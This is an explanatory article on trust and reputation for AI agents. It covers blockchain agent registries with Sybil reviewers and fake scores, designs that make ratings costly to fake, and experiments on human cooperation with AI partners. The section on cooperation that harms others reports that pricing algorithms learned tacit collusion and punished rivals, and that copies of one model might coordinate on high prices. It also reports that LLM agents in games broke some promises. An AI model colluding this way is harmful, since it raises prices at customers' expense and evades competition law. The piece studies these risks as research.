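The best evidence on whether real records meet these conditions comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers anyone can read. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. An agent's owner registers an identity for it, and other accounts can attach reviews to that identity. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

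| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers suspected of being Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews from suspected Sybils | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
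| Median cost of submitting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and more than half of those on Ethereum had no link to any description of what they did. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since people may reserve a name before they need it, and some platforms register identities in bulk and pass them on to users. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agents had been registered across such markets by October 2026, but with so many placeholders, that total is a poor measure of how many agents are working.

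In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many identities, in this case to write reviews. Xiong and colleagues suspected reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from a common source. This test could wrongly flag strangers who got their first funds from the same exchange or platform, and it could miss a careful attacker who used several sources. But the reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion. Groups of them reviewed long series of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, and on Base one account reviewed a single agent 1,181 times. Their purpose is less clear, because among agents with both suspected and other reviews, the suspected ones raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

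The registry bars owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a second account. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Scores have no common scale. Some reviewers rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100, and a few hundred entries recorded revenue in dollars. The limits on scores are so wide that one review can move an average to almost any value. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

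The designers of ERC-8004 had warned that simple averages would invite Sybil attacks. They left users and outside services to decide which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems for rating reviewers did not exist yet.

These markets are young, and there is little in them to steal. On Base, the median agent whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace had received about $0.70. But a fake review cost 1/259 of that, a fraction of a cent. When a dishonest agent can so easily look as good as an honest one, a high score doesn't help a counterpart tell them apart. The identities are also weak, because each is a token that its owner can transfer. Someone could buy an agent with a good record and exploit that record.

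Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, which an attacker can fully control only by supplying about half of the reviews. That would stop the single absurd score from distorting the rating, but it would do little else at current prices, since matching all 1,552 reviews of the most-reviewed agent would cost about $4 on Base. They therefore also propose requiring proof of a real transaction for each review, making reviewers put money at risk, and limiting each principal's influence however many accounts it opens.

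### Tying agents to principals

Limits per principal work only if someone can tell which accounts belong to the same principal. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and its blockchain identity. They also propose a separate reputation for each topic, so that an agent couldn't earn trust through small translation jobs and then use it to get hold of people's savings. So far they have tested parts of this with a prototype and simulations.

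Such a link would restore several of the conditions for reputation to work. A principal with a bad record couldn't escape it by opening a new account, and if it ran 100 agents, a fraud by one would damage the business of all of them. The firm that wrote the instructions would also bear the loss.

It would not make identity fully reliable. A firm can set up another company to act as the principal. Verifying the code doesn't show how the agent will behave if its instructions change, or if it relies on a model that the developer hosts and can update at any time. Firms may also be reluctant to let competitors see which agents are theirs and whom they buy from.

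How feasible this is depends on where the agents meet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent, so it can correct a dishonest one directly and hardly needs a reputation system. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. They could check who is behind each agent and expel a member that cheats, which makes this the most promising setting for reputation. In the third, the open internet, no central authority can do either, and controls depend on shared infrastructure that no single organisation runs.

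### Ratings that cost money to fake

Ramji and colleagues at Circle, a company that issues a digital dollar, tried to get round the identity problem by ignoring reviews and looking only at payments. Their method starts from the providers a buyer already pays, finds those providers' other customers, and looks at which new providers those customers use. It doesn't just count a provider's customers, because a cheat can create customers and pay itself.

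Suppose Ann has paid a weather service $4. Ben has paid $8 to the same weather service and $8 to a translation service that Ann doesn't know, while Cara has paid $1 to each. In the strictest version of the method, Ann's score for the translation service is 4, because it can't exceed what she has paid to services she knows. However many customers the translation service invents, they can't add more to its score than the real money it spends through them at the weather service.

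The researchers tested the idea on 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. For 22.8% of them, the best version's top recommendation was the provider they actually chose. The usual method, which recommends whatever similar customers use, managed 23.2%. To become the top recommendation for all 813 buyers, an attacker would have had to spend $8,259, or 20% of those buyers' total spending, compared with $358 (0.9%) under the usual method.

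The main figure overstates that protection in some cases. Reaching the top 25 for every buyer cost only $554, and reaching first place for the largest buyer alone cost $291, about 2% of what that buyer had spent. An attacker also receives real services for its money, so its net cost is lower if it can use them. The method assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses. Payments also don't show whether buyers were happy with the services they bought.

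New providers get no rating until an existing customer tries them, so honest newcomers again start at a disadvantage. If several agents share a wallet, their records merge, which makes the ratings less accurate.

### Limiting what a cheat can take

AgentValve instead limits how much honest agents can lose. Each agent extends a limited amount of credit to others it trusts, and a payment to a stranger goes through only if a chain of these links has enough unused credit to cover it. The system sets that credit aside until the buyer reports on the service. A good report releases the credit and creates new credit for the provider equal to the payment, while a bad report destroys the credit that was set aside.

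Suppose honest agents have two credit links of $10 each to a group of cheats. The group can put at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at any time, whether it has two members or 10,000, because every payment to it must cross one of those links. A newcomer can buy its first credit with a non-refundable fee of the same size, so a cheat gains nothing by paying $10 for the chance to steal $10.

The limit grows as a provider earns good reports, so this system doesn't remove the temptation that Gatta and colleagues describe. A provider that has honestly sold $1,000 of services may have $1,000 of credit to abuse, although its profit on those sales was much smaller. Dishonest buyers can also destroy other agents' credit by giving bad reports. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by capping the length of the chains. With at most four links, each dollar that attackers pay to honest agents lets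 them destroy no more than three dollars of credit between other honest agents.

The system also needs some founding members whom everyone can trust. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's prices, which is 4 to 21 times the median payment in Ramji's data, so the system would make sense for larger purchases or on cheaper blockchains.

### When cooperation harms someone else

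Whatever helps agents keep their promises to one another also helps them keep promises that hurt outsiders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as one of the three main ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with miscoordination and conflict. Two sellers that agree to keep prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense.

Suppose two sellers each earn 2 per period while both keep their prices high. A seller that secretly cuts its price earns 3 per period until the other notices, and then both earn 0. If the other notices after one period, the agreement is stable for any δ of at least 1/3. If it takes four periods, δ must be at least 0.76. Fast and reliable records therefore make price-fixing easier, as well as honest trade. A lasting identity also helps a cartel, since a member that cheats can't come back under another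 name. Cartel members could also use a rating system to punish a seller that undercut them, by giving it bad reviews.

Agents may not need an explicit agreement to keep prices high. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that cut its price. If competing sellers run copies of one model, each copy may also predict that the others will reason as it does, and so settle on the same high price. Such pricing would be hard to prosecute under laws that require an agreement between firms.

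Honest trade and collusion depend on somewhat different information. A buyer wants to know whether a seller delivered what it promised, while a cartel wants to know what each member charged. A registry could publish delivery records and keep prices private, but on a public blockchain competitors can usually read the payments too.

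## Whether people cooperate with AI agents as they do with strangers

People may not treat AI agents as they would treat a human stranger. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who might be less willing to let a car in from a side road if it drove itself and had no passengers. Perhaps she expects machines to be less cooperative than people, or perhaps she expects them to cooperate but minds less about taking advantage of them.

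### Same expectations, different treatment

To find out which it is, Karpus and colleagues ran nine online experiments with 1,975 Americans, each of whom played one game once. Some faced another person. Others faced a program that, according to the instructions, made its own choices and was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do. It cooperated as often as human players had. The first four experiments used these games, with each point worth two cents:

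- In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, players get 70 each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect. Someone who defects on a cooperator gets 100, and the cooperator gets nothing.
- Chicken is a snowdrift game. It has the same payoffs except that two defectors get nothing and a lone cooperator gets 20.
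- In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation brings 100 each, a defector always gets 50, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

| Decision | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
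| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, with no statistically significant differences. They cooperated less with the AI than with a person only in games where defecting on a cooperator would earn them more. In the stag hunt, defecting on a cooperator would have put them ahead of the AI but lowered their own earnings, and few did it. So a wish to beat machines doesn't explain the lower cooperation in other games.

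The evidence that people cooperate less with AI is much stronger for the trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Karpus and colleagues tested only for lower cooperation with AI. Under the more usual tests for a difference in either direction, the results in those two games would narrowly miss significance.

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the second move of the trust game, cooperating means giving up 30 points so that the other player gains 70, but the second player in the trust game knows her partner has already cooperated. With human partners, cooperation was much higher in the trust game (75%) than in the prisoner's dilemma (49%), while with the AI it was about the same (34% and 36%). Different people played the two games, but players seem to have felt obliged to repay a person's trust and not a program's.

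A final experiment with 326 people made the partner's kindness more obvious. The second player could let the first player choose how to divide the money, even though this could not earn the second player more than stopping the game would. The first player then either took all $2 or split it equally. Of the first players, 43% split it with a person and 22% with the AI. Those who took everything from the AI reported feeling much less guilty than those who did so from a person.

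Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt and the prospect of angry looks help to sustain cooperation between people, and that machines don't provoke the same feelings. They also considered whether people simply treat AI as an outsider, but this doesn't fit their results. Earlier research found that people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, and participants in this study did not expect less from AI.

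### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans in the first study.

| Decision | Japan, with a person | Japan, with the AI | US, with a person | US, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
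| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Neither of the Japanese gaps in the last two rows was statistically significant. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed, so people in Japan may still exploit AI partners more than human ones. There is stronger evidence that the gap between human and AI partners was smaller in Japan than in the United States, although this difference was clear in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

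The American data came from 2019 and the Japanese data from 2021, during the pandemic, which might have changed how people behaved. But Americans who played the trust game in 2020 still exploited the AI, so timing probably isn't the main explanation.

Participants also rated their emotions from 0 to 6 after seeing the result. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI by defecting, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. People in Japan felt similarly about exploiting people and AI.

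This fits the idea that guilt discourages people in Japan from defecting against AI partners, but the evidence is only correlational. The averages also leave out anyone whose guilt stopped them from defecting. Karpus and colleagues mention earlier findings that people in Japan are more likely to believe that robots can have emotions. They also suggest that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation even with a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's success, but they tested none of the three explanations.

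### Partners with a gender

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in Britain play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a supposedly new partner. In eight of the rounds, a label gave the partner's gender and whether it was a person or an AI. Participants chose whether to cooperate and predicted what the partner would do.

Participants cooperated with 50.7% of the partners labelled human and 47.8% of those labelled AI, which was not a significant difference. But their reasons for defecting differed. They had expected their partner to cooperate in 41.1% of their defections against AI, compared with 29.9% of those against humans. This kind of exploitation made up about 21% of all choices with AI and 15% with humans. Defection against a partner they expected to defect was slightly less common with AI (31% of choices, compared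 with 35% with humans), so the overall cooperation rates were similar.

| Partner's label | Cooperated with "human" | Cooperated with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary or fluid | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

Participants cooperated most with partners labelled female and least with those labelled male, whether the partner was human or AI. The gap between human and AI partners was significant only for those labelled female. Participants who defected on a female partner were especially likely to have expected her to cooperate. Giving an AI a female label may therefore increase cooperation with it, but it also carries over a pattern of exploitation found between people.

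All the partners in this experiment, including the "human" ones, were simulated and chose their moves at random. Participants who suspected this had less reason to treat "human" and AI partners differently, so the study may understate the gap. Bazazi and colleagues suggest instead that gender labels made the AI seem more human. They couldn't test this because the main rounds had no group without gender labels.

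### The machine penalty and agents that talk

People cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap researchers call the machine penalty. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that giving machines human faces or emotional expressions has done little to remove it, and that hiding that they are machines works better but is deceptive. Wang and colleagues instead tried changing how the machine behaves.

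They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time. Before choosing, the two players sent each other two messages. Some students played with other students, and the rest with agents that ran on the language model GPT-4. The agents came in three types, which differed only in one part of their instructions:

- Cooperative agents tried to maximise the partner's payoff as well as their own.
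- Selfish agents cared only about their own payoff.
- Fair agents wanted a high payoff for themselves and also cared about fairness and the partner, but put themselves first.

In half of the groups, students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". In the other half, they knew only that a partner could be either. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much less students cooperated with each type of agent than with each other.

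| Type of agent | Students knew it was a machine | Students knew only that it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Cooperative | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Selfish | 0.97 | 0.46 |

A gap of 0.52 means that roughly 70% of the students who played with other students cooperated more than the average student who played with a cooperative agent. Only the fair agents received as much cooperation as human partners did.

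The cooperative agents kept every promise, and students rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners. Students still cooperated less with these agents than with the fair agents, which sometimes broke their promises. The payoffs can't explain this, because students gained the least by defecting against partners that always cooperated. Defecting earned a student 10 extra points against a cooperator (80 instead of 70) and 30 against a defector (40 instead of 10).

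Wang and colleagues think fair agents succeeded because they behaved like strong reciprocators. Experts who read the agents' reasoning concluded that when they broke promises, it was mostly to avoid being exploited or ending up with less than their partner. Across all three types, students cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. But this doesn't show that an occasional broken promise makes people more cooperative, because the types also differed in other ways, including what they wrote in their messages.

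Students' beliefs about one another may have mattered more. At the end, they could earn a bonus by guessing how often other participants had cooperated. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest guesses, above even those who had played with humans. Guesses from students who had played with cooperative agents were split, as some expected others to return the agents' cooperation and some expected them to exploit it. A student's guess predicted their own cooperation better than anything else in the survey.

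They also suggest that the fair agents made up for the penalty by raising students' expectations, without removing it. Students who played with these agents expected more cooperation from others than students in the human groups did, but cooperated no more themselves. Among students who guessed that about half of the others cooperated, those with human partners cooperated more than those with any type of agent. Students also broke promises to agents more often than promises to people.

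The result may depend on the model as well as the instructions, and GPT-4 is now an old model. In simulations with the same instructions, fair agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more promises than those running on GPT-4.

### Payback or a norm about people?

In the American results, the label "AI" affected cooperation even though participants expected the AI to cooperate as often as a person. Second players in the trust game already knew that it had cooperated. These results rule out the simplest version of the idea that people cooperate in one-shot games only because they expect something in return, since the label would then matter only by changing what they expect.

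But none of these experiments measured whether people expected to meet their partner again, which is different from predicting the partner's move. Under the mismatch hypothesis, people might feel that they could meet a human stranger again, but not a program. Guilt could be part of the psychology that evolved to protect ongoing relationships, so the lower guilt towards AI isn't evidence against this hypothesis.

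The Chinese results even fit rather well with the view that people's instincts come from repeated dealings. In a lasting relationship, people gain nothing by being kind to a partner who will help regardless, but they have good reason to keep a fair partner happy. Someone with instincts formed this way would therefore exploit the cooperative agents and treat the fair ones with more care. Strong reciprocity explains this less easily, since strong reciprocators should have treated the cooperative agents at least as well as the fair ones. Students may also have thought of their ten machine partners as one program that might remember them, in which case the encounters would not have felt like one-shot games.

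A norm of cooperation that covers only people would explain why Americans expected cooperation from the AI but felt little need to return it. It would also make the difference between countries less surprising, because societies can disagree about whom a norm covers. But Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) found that people dividing resources discriminated similarly towards human and AI recipients. A better test would pay participants to guess how others judge someone who exploits an AI, as Krupka and Weber did for the dictator game. If most participants think others see nothing wrong with exploiting an AI, the norm doesn't cover AI.

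Participants may also have cared about the other player's earnings, and an AI has no use for money. In the first experiments, the instructions mentioned the AI's points but not what would happen to them. The Japanese participants had no indication that anyone would benefit, and nobody did. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bazazi and colleagues mention a recipient for the AI's points. So concern for the other player's earnings predicts less cooperation with AI in all these studies, even if there is no special norm about people. That concern can't explain why 34% of American second players still shared with the AI. They may have been following a habit or imagining someone behind the program.

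In two of their later experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI's earnings would go to "the institution which the AI represents", but people still exploited it in the trust game. They may not have felt much sympathy for an unnamed institution. The 2025 paper cites research in which people shared more with a computer when its payoff determined another person's earnings. Real AI agents usually act for someone, so people might treat them better than these experiments suggest if they know who will bear the loss.
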